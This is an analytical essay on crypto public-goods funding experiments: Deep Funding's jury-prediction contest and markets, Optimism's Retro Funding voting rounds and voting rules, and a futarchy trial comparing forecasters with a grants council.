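Simple models did well. A team from Bhutan that joined about five hours before the deadline fitted weights directly to the jurors' answers, with no other information about the projects, and reached the top of the public leaderboard. The team then tried discounting jurors who voted rarely or contradicted themselves, but this made the predictions worse, apparently because there was too little data to throw any away. Another contestant trained a neural network on each project's position in the web of comparisons, which reached the provisional top ten but scored nothing on the hidden answers. A flexible model can easily fit the noise in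 a few hundred comparisons.

The Bhutan team also questioned what the jurors were being asked. A project's past contribution to Ethereum can differ from the good that another dollar would do there. An ageing project with many competitors, for example, might have contributed a lot but have little use for more funding. Contestants couldn't correct for this because the prize went to whoever best predicted the jurors' answers to the organisers' question.

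In the parallel prediction market, traders bet more than $10,000 on the jury's decisions. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss, which the organisers called good news in their update. The profits suggest that some people could predict the jury better than the market prices did, but Gasquez worries that entering the market early may have mattered more than having a good model. He also points out that no process exists yet for checking whether the final weights are good, and asks for a hypothesis about Deep Funding that evidence could refute.

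The organisers had put about $44,000 into the market so that traders would always have something to trade against, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the $6,000 loss as the cost of information, assuming the closing prices were nearer to the jurors' scores than the starting prices were. Comparing both sets of prices with the jury's weights would be an easy test of this assumption, but the update doesn't include that comparison.

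The size of that deposit also affects the allocation, because the smaller it is, the more a given trade moves the prices. The organisers say the weights shouldn't depend on the deposit's size, and they are looking for a market formula that avoids this.

### The $350,000 round

The larger round was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), a set of funding rounds that began in October 2025. Gitcoin's page for the round names the Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin as the funders. A forum member's table in *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification* also lists $175,000 from Buterin for the wider developer-tools programme.

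Forty-four of the candidates carried over from the trial without any check. The trial's winning model picked another 80, and the organisers removed 27 of these because they had no recent activity or were labelled as apps in their own descriptions. Jurors influenced this selection only through comparisons they had made among other projects months earlier. Treating each repository as a separate candidate also excluded Grow the Pie, an analytics project that divides its code among three repositories, none of which qualified alone.

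Allan Niemerg, who built the Verdict voting tool, opened it to the public in December 2025. Anyone with an ENS name (a readable name registered on Ethereum) could take part. Buterin reposted the announcement and many people visited, but after about three months there had been only about 50 logins, and roughly 20 jurors had completed the process. In their spring 2026 update, the organisers counted about 50 evaluators, which probably includes people who stopped partway. They reported 200 comparisons between the main repositories, about what 20 jurors would produce at the intended ten each, as well as 50 originality scores and 240 judgments about dependencies.

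Most of the useful answers came from personal messages to people the organisers already knew, or from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, sat down with a maintainer. Niemerg concludes that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the interface. He proposes funding a project only if someone associated with it completes the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but each would also have a project competing for the same fund.

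Trading was even sparser, with model builders placing about $1,500 in trades by the spring update, less than in the trial and equal to 0.4% of the fund. The leading repositories, Foundry (a toolkit for developers) and go-ethereum, stood at 3.3% and 3.1%, about three times an equal share. In the fit that gave the proposals repository 17%, go-ethereum had 16%. With so little trading, many prices probably remain close to where the trial's winning model set them.

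### What the round's models learned

On 3 June 2026, about two weeks before the GG24 contest closed, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant called Achankun reports spending three months before the release reducing an error score from 0.43 to 0.26. The score is a sum of absolute differences, so half of it, about 13%, is the share of money in the wrong place. Achankun then copied the 50 published weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and rose to first place with an error near zero.

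That list would be a terrible way to hand out money, and the organisers withheld other answers so that copying wouldn't win the final ranking. But leaderboard scores mean little once the answers are public. Even the earlier 13% is an imperfect measure of how well a model can predict a jury, because Achankun made 62 submissions and adjusted the model after seeing the scores.

The organisers also released 171 individual comparisons, which covered 59 repositories and left 39 with no direct evidence. Ash, another contestant, used the jurors' answers for the 59 and prepared three versions of the rest. These versions gave the 39 between 19% and 24.5% of the total, or $66,000 to $86,000 of the fund, and the released comparisons gave no direct basis for choosing one version over another.

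The jurors' sparse answers could also be read in more than one way. Fitting weights directly to them gave surprisingly large weights to Vyper, a programming language, and Viem, a coding library. Ash took this as evidence that jurors valued them more than the models had predicted, and noted that Claude had missed Vyper too. A contestant called wizofoz09 thought the weights implausible and pulled them back towards a prior estimate. Either could be right, and a few more comparisons would do more to settle the question than another model would.

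A contestant called i-anasop tried replacing the jury with a measure of how much other software relies on each project. The measure was *PageRank*, which rates an item highly when many other items, especially highly rated ones, link to it. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Jurors gave the most weight to programs for running Ethereum and to its technical specifications, which little else in the list depends on. They gave only moderate weight to blst, a cryptographic library that 26 of the repositories use.

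The correlation of −0.13 is too weak to support the contestant's claim that dependency is the opposite of importance. With 50 to 98 projects, two unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of that size by chance. It still means that a formula based on links would have distributed the money quite differently. Jurors who rate a library modestly at the top level aren't necessarily denying that it matters, because Deep Funding also pays libraries by having the main projects pass on part of their money.

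The organisers had planned to publish the evaluations, settle the market and set the payments when the next set of rounds, GG25, ended. After the model contest closed on 19 June 2026, contestants were still waiting for a final ranking. In July, *Q2 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) said that Gitcoin's funding would move away from Ethereum and open-source software towards local projects such as mutual aid and physical spaces, and it didn't mention a Deep Funding payout. As of early December 2026, neither a final allocation nor a review of the round appears to be public.

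### What jurors saw before they answered

Niemerg added AI to the voting tool because jurors in the trial often had to compare projects they barely knew, with no sense of scale. In Verdict, each project comes with a short AI-written summary, and each pair comes with a recommended winner, a multiplier and a reason. He calls the recommendation a "calibration anchor" and says it was meant to give jurors one informed view they could accept or dispute. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta similarly wanted well-chosen starting weights to anchor traders and maintainers, so some influence on people's answers was intended.

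Niemerg had first asked language models to imitate the ten most prolific jurors. The imitations tended to choose whichever project came first in the alphabet and to answer "5 times" regardless of what the underlying weights implied, so he tied the recommendations closely to Gasquez's weights. The recommendations are therefore largely one person's ranking, to which a language model has added reasons.

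Gasquez's ranking also influenced the summaries. Without guidance, the model wrote promotional text that made every project sound important, so Niemerg gave it each project's place in the ranking and examples of how to describe projects at different levels. The resulting summaries were more factual, with details such as a program's market share. But their wording would still hint at the expected answer to a juror who ignored the recommendation and read only the summaries.

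Estimates of value also influenced which repositories jurors compared. Jurors first picked the three they considered most valuable from a list sorted by estimated value, and those near the top got more attention. The tool then offered seven random repositories, which jurors could swap for others. Niemerg wanted more answers about the projects likely to receive the most money. Focusing on them is sensible, but it leaves fewer chances to discover that a project near the bottom should rank higher.

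Jurors liked the help, especially the summaries, which one juror called "the BEST part of the app". Others said they felt more confident, and some answered questions they might otherwise have skipped. These benefits matter because it is hard to get jurors to answer at all, and a juror who guesses about a project they have never heard of isn't exercising much control.

The risk is *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. If jurors move towards the recommendations, their answers will look more consistent and easier to predict, and both would count as progress on the problems Niemerg found in the trial. Contestants would then gain from copying the recommended ranking, and the market would pay traders who bet on it. Gasquez has competed in both the contest and the market, and other contestants have used his published weights in their models. An error in those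 weights could therefore end up looking like the jury's opinion, even if everyone acts in good faith.

No published analysis compares jurors' answers with and without the suggestions. The trial offers a rough baseline because its jurors judged 44 of the same repositories without suggestions, but they were different people, and some opinions will have changed since. A better test would hide the recommendation for a random half of the pairs and compare how often jurors chose the recommended project in each half. With 200 comparisons, that test could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but it would miss a smaller effect, which could still move a lot of money.

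### Weights that maintainers started from

Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI-suggested weights they started from nearly always had the three to five most important dependencies right. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contestant i-anasop reasoned that most people would change only a few numbers, and so based a forecast of the jury mainly on the AI's weights.

The organisers had released the jury's final weights for three projects, which had 162 dependencies among them. The AI's weights alone had an error of 1.037, and adding other signals reduced it only to 0.910. If 1.037 is the total for all three projects, as other contestants' scores suggest, the jury's final weights moved about 17% of the money within each project compared with the AI's weights. Another contestant also started from the AI's weights and predicted only the corrections, reasoning that these weights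 already contained most of the information.

This is consistent with anchoring, but also with maintainers looking at good suggestions and agreeing with them. The final weights contain some evidence that people thought for themselves. In Prysm, a program that helps to run Ethereum, three dependencies have exactly 20% each and the next has 10%, which look like numbers a person typed. In Checkpointz, a smaller tool, the top three dependencies hold 96% of the weight, so a maintainer who corrects only those has dealt with nearly all the money. The other 20 libraries share 4%, and an uncorrected suggestion could easily double or halve what one of them receives.

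It is hard to generalise from three projects when the contest covered 83. Almost all the judgments about dependencies came from Mehta's sessions with maintainers, because hardly anyone completed the task alone. Niemerg found that people needed to talk through their reasoning and get some coaching. This help probably improved the answers, but it also makes the maintainers' own views harder to separate from the influence of the AI's starting weights and the organiser's questions.

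### Who decides which answers count

Anyone with an ENS name can submit comparisons, so the organisers need a way to reject careless or dishonest ones. A three-person committee called the *meta-jury* does this, accepting those with strong explanations. Its members are Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, and any two of them can vote to add another. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap.

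Coathup and Svenson belong to the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three associations whose repositories carried over from the trial. Mehta recruited many of the jurors and collected most of the dependency data. They may well be the best people for the job, and there is no sign that they have misused their position. But a committee that accepts or rejects individual answers can change the result without changing the formula. If jurors split 60 to 40 over a pair and the committee rejects most of the minority's answers because it finds their explanations weak, the accepted answers will look close to unanimous.

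The quality of an explanation is also an imperfect guide to the quality of the judgment. An expert in a hurry may write one line, while someone who knows little can rephrase the reason Verdict displays beside the recommendation. The organisers list the committee's acceptance rate among their measures of progress, but their update doesn't report it. Publishing the rejected answers too, with the committee's reasons, would let outsiders recalculate the weights and see how much the selection mattered.

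According to Gitcoin's page, the round's operators, like jurors, can override a market price. They can do so when they suspect manipulation, such as models that give every repository but one a weight of zero. With only $1,500 in trades, this is a reasonable protection against someone buying a large share of the fund cheaply. But the page gives no threshold for how far a price must move before anyone can step in, so the operators are left to decide when the market is wrong.

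## Optimism's retroactive grants: voting on projects, then metrics, then algorithms

Deep Funding asks people about projects and uses models to answer the questions people didn't get to. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum more cheaply, kept roughly the same group of voters for two years but changed what they voted on. They voted on projects in 2023, on the metrics that score projects in mid-2024, and on the algorithms that combine those metrics in 2025. Each change made their control over the grants less direct, so the programme is useful for comparing how much influence people have with each kind of vote.

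The programme, Retro Funding, paid for work already done. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin's reasoning that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Optimism's motto was "impact = profit", meaning that a project should get as much out of Optimism as it had contributed. Optimism paid in its own token, OP, and the first four rounds were worth more than $100 million.

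The voters, called *badgeholders*, made up the Citizens' House. Each had one vote regardless of how many tokens they owned, and there were about 150 of them until 2025.

### Round 3: voting on projects

In late 2023, 145 badgeholders had a month to divide 30 million OP among 643 applicants. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports that the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, which would be about 90 seconds per applicant if they reviewed them all. Badgeholders could choose which applications to review, and some mostly chose projects they already knew and liked.

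A project received the median of the amounts that badgeholders proposed for it, scaled to fit the budget, but only if at least 17 of them had voted on it. This gave applicants strange incentives. Suppose 20 admirers each propose 60,000 OP for a project, making its median 60,000. If 25 lukewarm badgeholders then propose 20,000 each, the median drops to 20,000, so the project does better if only its admirers vote. But a project with only 12 votes needs five more to qualify, even if they come from lukewarm badgeholders. Applicants sent badgeholders many messages (more than 15 each, in a small poll), and several badgeholders complained that the round had become a popularity contest.

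The rewards were also fairly even. A project in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median project got 45,000. The organisers thought this undervalued the best work and favoured small teams. Protocol Guild, which represents more than 100 full-time Ethereum contributors, received the most, at 660,000 OP. That was about 6,000 per person, while individual applicants averaged 15,000.

The organisers also complained about where the money went. Nearly all of the top 30 recipients served Ethereum in general, and the fifth of projects that brought Optimism the most fee revenue got only 5% of the rewards. This could be because badgeholders judged badly in a hurry, but many of them also thought the money was for public goods that can't easily earn an income. By that standard, they allocated it quite successfully.

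### How the counting rule affects the result

Optimism used a different voting rule in each of its first three rounds. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules, treating each ballot as one voter's proposed division of the whole budget.

Round 1 used *quadratic* voting, which scored each project by adding up the square roots of the amounts voters gave it. A voter who puts 100 tokens on one project adds 10 to its score, while one who puts 25 on each of four projects adds 5 to each, or 20 in all. This favours people who spread their votes and narrows the gap between projects.

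Round 2 took the *mean*, which gives minorities a proportional say. If a third of the voters give everything to one project, it gets at least a third of the money. But the mean also lets voters gain by exaggerating. If one voter wants a 75/25 split between two projects and another wants 0/100, the mean is 37.5/62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100/0, the result moves to 50/50, which is closer to what they really want.

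The *median* in Round 3 limits what one extreme ballot can do, for the reasons Galton gave. It can also shut out a minority completely: if two of three voters give everything to A and the third gives everything to B, B gets nothing. And because the medians for different projects rarely add up to 100%, the organisers have to rescale them, which creates a new way to cheat. The table adapts an example from the paper, with shares in per cent:

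| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's honest ballot | 57 | 24 | 19 |
| Voter 2 | 39 | 48 | 13 |
| Voter 3 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Medians, rescaled | 50.6 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Medians, rescaled, if voter 1 claims 60/20/20 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Majoritarian Phantom rule, with either ballot | 44 | 28 | 28 |

When everyone votes honestly, the medians are 44, 24 and 19, which add up to only 87. By pretending to want less for B, voter 1 changes the scaling and brings the result closer to 57/24/19. The total difference across the three projects falls from about 13 points to 10.

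Briman and colleagues recommend the *Majoritarian Phantom* rule, which Freeman and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each project, the rule adds imaginary votes, called phantoms, to the real votes, with one more phantom than there are voters. The phantoms start at 0% and rise to 100% one after another, raising the medians, and the rule stops when the medians add up to 100%. In the example, this lifts B and C to 28% each, and voter 1's false ballot makes no difference. With three or more projects, no voter can bring the result closer to their real wish by lying, as measured by the total gap used above. The rule also minimizes the total gap between the result and everyone's ballots. Like the ordinary median, it doesn't guarantee minorities a proportional share.

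In simulations based on Round 4 ballots, the phantom rule was the hardest to manipulate by bribing voters, removing them or concentrating one person's votes. Its advantage over the medians that Optimism had used was often modest, and the differences in how unequal the rewards were and how close they came to a "true" allocation were mostly not statistically significant. The mean and quadratic rules came closest to the true allocation. This result is almost built into the test, because each simulated ballot was half the true allocation and half random noise, which averages out. A bias that many voters share, such as a fondness for famous projects, would not average out.

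dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, describe the same dilemma: medians resist conflicts of interest but compress the differences between projects, while means and quadratic rules preserve more information but are more fragile.

### Round 4: voting on metrics

In its next round, in mid-2024, Optimism had badgeholders vote on metrics instead of projects. The round had 10 million OP for about 230 applications on the *Superchain*, the family of blockchains built with Optimism's software. Badgeholders chose among 16 metrics, such as the transaction fees a project generated or the number of new users it attracted, and gave each metric they chose a percentage of their ballot. Optimism then divided each metric's percentage among the projects according to their scores on it.

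Suppose projects A, B and C generated fees of 10,000, 1,000 and 100, and attracted 100, 300 and 600 new users. Some metrics also came in a logarithmic version, which here would score the fees as 4, 3 and 2. Three ballots would turn into these shares, in per cent:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: all on fees | 90.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Voter 2: all on fees, logarithmic | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
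| Voter 3: half on fees, half on new users | 50.0 | 19.5 | 30.5 |
| Median | 50.0 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| Median, rescaled | 54.5 | 21.3 | 24.2 |

The last two steps follow Briman and colleagues' description of the rule. Optimism then capped rewards at 500,000 OP per project and dropped any project due less than 1,000 OP.

If voter 2 had picked ordinary fees instead of the logarithmic version, A would have received 90.1% and C only 0.9%. With 108 voters, one such choice matters far less, but Optimism's official review, *Retro Funding 4*, acknowledges that badgeholders didn't clearly understand what the logarithmic scale did. The review's illustration is confusing. In it, a project with 1,000 transactions gets half as much as one with 10,000, which is right only if the scale starts at 100 transactions. On a plain logarithm, it would get three quarters as much, because the base-10 logarithms of 1,000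 and 10,000 are 3 and 4.

Voting took about 2 hours, down from 16. Of the badgeholders who answered a survey, 71% thought metrics measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects one by one. Rewards were also much less even. Carl Cervone, who co-founded Open Source Observer, the organisation that built the metrics, puts a top-10% project at 117,000 OP and the median project at 13,000 in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with about two to one in Round 3.

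Neither the survey nor the steeper rewards show that the money went to better projects. A badgeholder who replied to Optimism's *Season 7* plans thought that people liked Round 4 because its rewards were the least flat, and that it ranked projects no better than later rounds did. Fees and users are very unevenly distributed across projects, so a formula based on them gives a few projects large rewards without anyone having to propose a large sum.

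Before the round, 38 badgeholders had answered questions about what they wanted to reward, and Cervone compared their answers with the 108 ballots:

| | Preferred quality (survey) | Preferred growth (survey) | Weight on quality metrics (ballots) | Weight on growth metrics (ballots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 47% | 24% | 35% | 15% |
| Network | 39% | 16% | 9% | 41% |

The ballots matched the survey on users but reversed it on the network. The people who answered the survey may have been unusual, or badgeholders may have changed their minds in the month or more between the survey and the vote. Cervone also notes that some quality metrics they had discussed, such as how efficiently a project used the network, were not on the list. If that was the main reason for the reversal, the ballots reflect the available options more than what people wanted.

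The ballots also fell into three blocs. About a quarter of voters gave fees an average weight of 47%. Just over a fifth preferred logarithmic metrics, which spread the money more evenly. The rest, a little over half, mixed several measures of users. If everyone had voted like the fee bloc, a top-10% project would have received 16 times as much as the median one, compared with 6 times for the logarithmic bloc. But the blocs came from a clustering program, and Cervone calls the largest a catch-all, so voters in the same bloc may not have shared the same aims.

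The median ballot used five metrics, but many metrics counted only "trusted users", the addresses that a model judged likely to belong to real people. These metrics carried 44% of the total weight. Nobody voted on the definition of a trusted user, and whoever set it had more influence over the allocation than any badgeholder. Some badgeholders thought the model excluded too many real people, and others thought it let in bots. It also missed most users of apps that create a new address for each customer, because a new address has no history and looks like a bot's.

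### Rounds 5 and 6: back to projects

Optimism returned to project voting for two rounds in late 2024, but gave each voter a single category of 20 to 30 projects. In Round 5 it also separated experts from non-experts. The two groups chose quite differently, and about 80% of survey respondents preferred the experts' allocation.

Rewards in Round 5 were again very flat. Cervone's explanation, in a reply to *Lessons learned*, is that many badgeholders like to give every useful project 1% or 2% but hesitate to give any project more than 10%. Cervone's rough estimate, from memory, is that a small project would get 1% to 2% and a large one 3% to 5%. A large project could then collect 5% to 10% by splitting itself into five small ones.

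Voters in Round 6 rated the projects and then chose a curve to turn their ratings into money. The default curve was steep. Only one ballot was very flat, down from 35 in Round 5, and a top-10% project got 2.5 times as much as the median project. *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (Cervone, 2024) suggests that the default nudged voters, though they had also seen complaints about the previous round. It is hard to tell what they would have chosen unprompted, as with the suggested weights in Deep Funding's voting tool.

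Open Source Observer entered its reports and its data infrastructure separately. Badgeholders read the reports and gave them 88,000 OP, more than any other entry. The infrastructure behind the reports took much more work but received 36,000 OP. Cervone concluded that voters reward what they can see and that the solution was better measurement, which Open Source Observer provides.

### Season 7: voting on algorithms

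In early 2025 badgeholders went from voting on metrics to voting on *evaluation algorithms*, formulas that turn data about projects into rewards. Optimism set aside 8 million OP for applications and another 8 million for developer tools, to pay out monthly over six months. For each fund, badgeholders held an approval vote on three algorithms.

*Retro Funding S7*, posted by cerv1.eth (Cervone's username), describes the algorithms for applications. These algorithms used transactions, fees, active users and the value of deposited assets, and measured each in three ways: the current month's figure (adoption), any increase since the previous month (growth) and the lower of the two months' figures (retention).

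| Project | Last month | This month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rising | 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Falling | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

*Superscale* emphasised adoption, *Acceleratooor* growth, and *Goldilocks* retention and balance. Goldilocks won with 53 approvals, against 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor. It was described as supporting steady projects, but the table shows that a project that has just lost half its business scores the same as one that has held steady at the same level, and this holds for any weighting of the three measures.

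The algorithms for developer tools were harder to follow. They treated projects, programmers and tools as a network. Applications with more activity started with more "trust". This flowed to the tools the applications used and to the programmers who worked on the applications, then from those programmers to other tools they engaged with. *Arcturus* favoured widely used tools, *Bellatrix* fast-growing ones and *Canopus* those with active communities of developers. The vote page by cerv1.eth shows 51 approvals for Arcturus, 45 for Canopus and 13 for Bellatrix.

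About twice the required 44 badgeholders took part in each vote. The published figures imply roughly 91 and 95 voters, who gave 105 and 109 approvals, so the great majority must have approved only one algorithm.

The forum discussion of Carl Cervone's *Retro Funding S7* post on developer tools shows some of the difficulties voters faced. One participant asked a careful question about a setting called the "decay factor" and assumed that raising it would make old activity count for less. It did the opposite, because the number was a half-life, and Cervone agreed that it needed a clearer name. A badgeholder objected that voters had "extremely little control" and couldn't see what their choice would do, since projects were still signing up. The sample results used participants from earlier rounds. Another wanted "more winners, rather than different winners". Canopus came closest to that, since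 it was described as spreading rewards across a broader variety of projects, but the leading tools changed little between algorithms, and three tools were in the top five of all three sample results.

The menu was narrow partly because only Open Source Observer could propose algorithms. Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* reserved that right for contributors who had implemented metrics in Round 4, and only one qualified. Open Source Observer could also revise the winning algorithm every month without a vote, unless the change substantially altered its strategic direction. A badgeholder called mel.eth argued that the new system took power from voters and gave it to whoever defined the method. Cervone replied that Open Source Observer didn't want to be the only provider, that its code was open, and that connecting the data had to come first. This is a fair account of the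 workload, but it doesn't answer the objection, because open code doesn't give voters the power to change the payments.

### What the grants achieved

By July 2025, Optimism had awarded 6.6 million OP to 200 of the 325 projects that applied to the applications fund. In *Part 2* of a review of the season, Cervone reports that deposits in participating projects rose by $800 million (21%) between January and June. Excluding Uniswap and Morpho, the two largest gainers, deposits fell by $235 million. Cervone says these figures don't establish whether the grants caused the changes, and recommends funding a random half of borderline projects to find out.

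Optimism's revenue was 1.17 times the cost of the season's grants, up from 0.56 in Round 4, and the review also presents this as better value. The ratio rose because Optimism gave away fewer tokens and each was worth about 30% less in ETH (Ethereum's currency). Revenue fell slightly, from 3,258 to 3,177 ETH, and it came from the whole network, including projects that received no grants.

### Season 8 and the end of the programme

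Optimism was pleased with the algorithms but not with the voting on them. *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reported that choosing between algorithms had proved too abstract, and that many voters had picked whichever one most benefited their favourite projects. Some badgeholders had suspected the same in Round 4, where the voting tool showed how projects scored, so voters could design their ballots to favour particular projects. The organisers also worried that frequent changes of algorithm would make rewards unpredictable for the people who relied on them.

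Checking how a formula treats familiar projects can be a reasonable way to choose one. Someone who knows that a tool is essential, and sees an algorithm give it almost nothing, has good evidence against the algorithm. *Lessons learned* observes that people reveal their true opinions only after seeing a result. But the method works poorly when voters know only the famous projects or have a stake in one of them, and a vote total can't show how much of the support came from expertise.

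In Season 8, which began in the summer of 2025, Open Source Observer maintained the algorithms under the Optimism Foundation's oversight, and citizens voted only on budgets and the scope of each fund. The Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* began with 87 million OP for a year and ended with at most 5 million for the season, down from 16 million in Season 7. The board cited the weak crypto market and the work still needed to show that the programme was effective. GFX Labs, a critic, had asked the board to show that the grants did more good than destroying the tokens would.

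Citizens could then veto the budgets but not amend them. The Citizens' House had grown to more than 1,000 members in three groups (blockchains, apps and individual users), and each group held a third of the vote. For the applications fund, the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records 137 vetoes, all from users. They came from 13.7% of the users but made up 4.6% of the weighted total, and the budget passed.

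In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would stop for at least 12 months and that the Foundation might propose other uses for some or all of the 775 million OP still reserved for the program. It explained that Optimism's strategy was to concentrate on its own software and on business customers. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that letting the community allocate money no longer suited that strategy.

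When Season 9 ended in June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause of the Citizens' House and said the Foundation would propose taking over treasury management. It noted low and falling participation, and suggested that members might now have less at stake in Optimism's decisions. They also had much less to decide, since Optimism had stopped asking them to choose projects, metrics or algorithms.

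## Forecasters against a grants council at Optimism

While badgeholders were choosing algorithms for Retro Funding in early 2025, Optimism tested whether a market could choose grants better than a committee, the Grants Council. These grants were meant to produce future growth rather than reward past work. A crowd of forecasters and the Council each picked five projects from the same list, and Optimism compared how the projects did over the next three months.

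### Futarchy and conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy as a way to separate goals from forecasts. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) quotes him as saying that people would "vote on values but bet on beliefs". A group would agree on a metric, traders would bet on which option would improve it most, and the option they favored would take effect automatically.

The predictions come from *conditional markets*. Suppose a fund can give one grant, to project A or project B, and its members have voted to maximise growth in deposits. The fund opens two markets for each project, one on how much its deposits will grow with the grant and one on how much they will grow without it. It refunds every trade whose condition isn't met, so traders can ignore that possibility, as they can with Deep Funding's conditional tokens.

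| Project | Forecast growth with the grant | Forecast growth without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| B | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The grant does more good at B, because total growth would be $15 million if B gets it and $12 million if A does. But a fund that looks only at the first column, growth with a grant, would choose A, which hardly needs the money. Optimism's contest used only that measure. Forecasters predicted how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts got funding.

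Conditional prices can also mislead when someone other than the market makes the decision. If the fund's directors choose after a private audit, a grant to A would suggest that A had passed, so the "with grant" price would reflect that good news as well as the effect of the money. *Quick proposal futarchy regrantor using manifund please* argues that a market avoids this problem if its result is binding, as it was at Optimism.

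### How the contest worked

The metric was *total value locked* (TVL), the dollar value of what users have deposited in applications such as lending and trading services. Forecasters predicted how much a project's seven-day average TVL on the main Superchain networks would change between 20 March and 12 June 2025, according to the data site DefiLlama. Anyone could look up the result, whereas in Deep Funding's market, forecasters predict jurors' opinions.

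Deciding what counts as a deposit still takes some interpretation. In the discussion of Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a council member complained that the figures left out about $400 million that one grant recipient, Spark, had on the networks. A Foundation employee replied that this money was idle and only $20 million was in active use.

Optimism Foundation's *Decision Market Mission* set aside 500,000 OP for the forecasters' choices. A company called Butter ran the market. Optimism's growth team recommended 23 candidates, of which 22 appear in the final analysis. Each winner was to get 100,000 OP. A project chosen by both the forecasters and the council could receive only one grant, so the council's leftover grants went to projects further down its list.

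Forecasters traded with play tokens, so nobody could lose real money. Newcomers got 50, and people with a record in Optimism's governance got more. The profits in Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) imply that some winners started with 450. Each project had UP and DOWN tokens like those in Deep Funding's market, but the payout depended on how much the project's TVL grew. The published prices imply a scale from zero to $100 million, with every project starting at $50 million. The 30 best forecasters shared 10,000 OP. Butter ranked the projects by their average price over the final 24 hours to make last-minute manipulation harder.

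According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part, excluding 4,122 suspected bots that the organisers removed. The forecasters made 5,898 trades, about 14 each. Most of them (88.6%) were new to Optimism's governance, although the organisers had expected existing participants to be the keenest.

### What the two sides chose

| Rank | Forecasters (predicted TVL increase) | Grants Council (score) |
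|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool ($59 million) | Extra Finance (34) |
| 2 | SuperForm ($48 million) | Rocket Pool (27) |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets ($47 million) | SuperForm (26) |
| 4 | Avantis ($44 million) | Gyroscope (19) |
| 5 | Polynomial ($41.2 million) | Reservoir (17) |
| 6 | Silo ($41.2 million) | Balancer & Beets (16) |

The forecasters' and the council's top five lists had two projects in common. Two random lists would share at least two about 31% of the time. The top ten lists shared seven projects according to Optimism's tables, though its text gives six. Random lists would share seven or more only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters and the council probably agreed to some extent about which projects were promising.

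Over the 84 days, TVL grew by $32.5 million more at the forecasters' five projects than at the council's five. Most of that gap came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. If it had taken Reservoir's place, most of the forecasters' lead would have disappeared. The forecasters picked the two best performers among all the selected projects, but also the worst. Optimism suggests that forecasters may be more willing than committees to take risks, which is plausible, but each list had only three projects that the other lacked.

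The forecasts were far too high. The five predictions add up to $239.2 million, but a council member who replied to the analysis put the actual increase at about $31 million, which would make the forecast nearly eight times the actual figure. This agrees with the official analysis, which found that the forecast was about $200 million too high.

Rocket Pool, the forecasters' favourite, finished with a TVL of zero. It issues a token that people can deposit in other applications, and Optimism says there was confusion about whether those deposits would count as Rocket Pool's own. The council made the same mistake, ranking it second. In a well-functioning market, a trader who had read the definition could have made an easy profit by betting against Rocket Pool. Excluding it doesn't make the forecast accurate, because the other four predictions still total $180 million.

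The starting price may explain much of the error. Every project started at $50 million, and even the one ranked tenth had a forecast of $37.4 million. With prices this high, a forecaster could make money by buying DOWN on every project without knowing which was best, and at least one participant held only DOWN bets. A place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of skill at choosing projects.

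The council ranked the projects but didn't predict any amounts, so the trial can compare the two sides' choices but not their forecasting accuracy.

### Whether the grants caused the growth

A project can grow after receiving a grant without growing because of it. In a follow-up posted under Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the organisers tried to isolate the grants' effect with a *regression discontinuity*, which compares candidates just above a cutoff with those just below. These candidates should be nearly alike except that some got the grant. Polynomial, in fifth place, beat Silo by 0.41237 to 0.41201, a difference of only $36,000 in predicted growth.

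At first the grants appeared to increase TVL. After the analysts accounted for each project's growth since December 2024, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The market seems to have picked some projects that were already growing. Choosing them was a sensible response to the question the forecasters were asked, but it may be a poor use of grant money.

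The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. Its 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects, five of which it counted as funded. It also counted Silo as unfunded, but the council's list shows that Silo and three of the next four projects below the cutoff each received 100,000 OP from the council. Unless those grants arrived too late to matter, the study was partly comparing funded projects with other funded projects, which would make the market's grants look less effective than they were.

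### Prices inside the metric

TVL in dollars can rise while people are withdrawing their deposits. Suppose an application holds 10,000 ETH at $2,000 each, for a TVL of $20 million. If users withdraw a tenth of the ETH and its price rises by 30%, TVL rises to $23.4 million.

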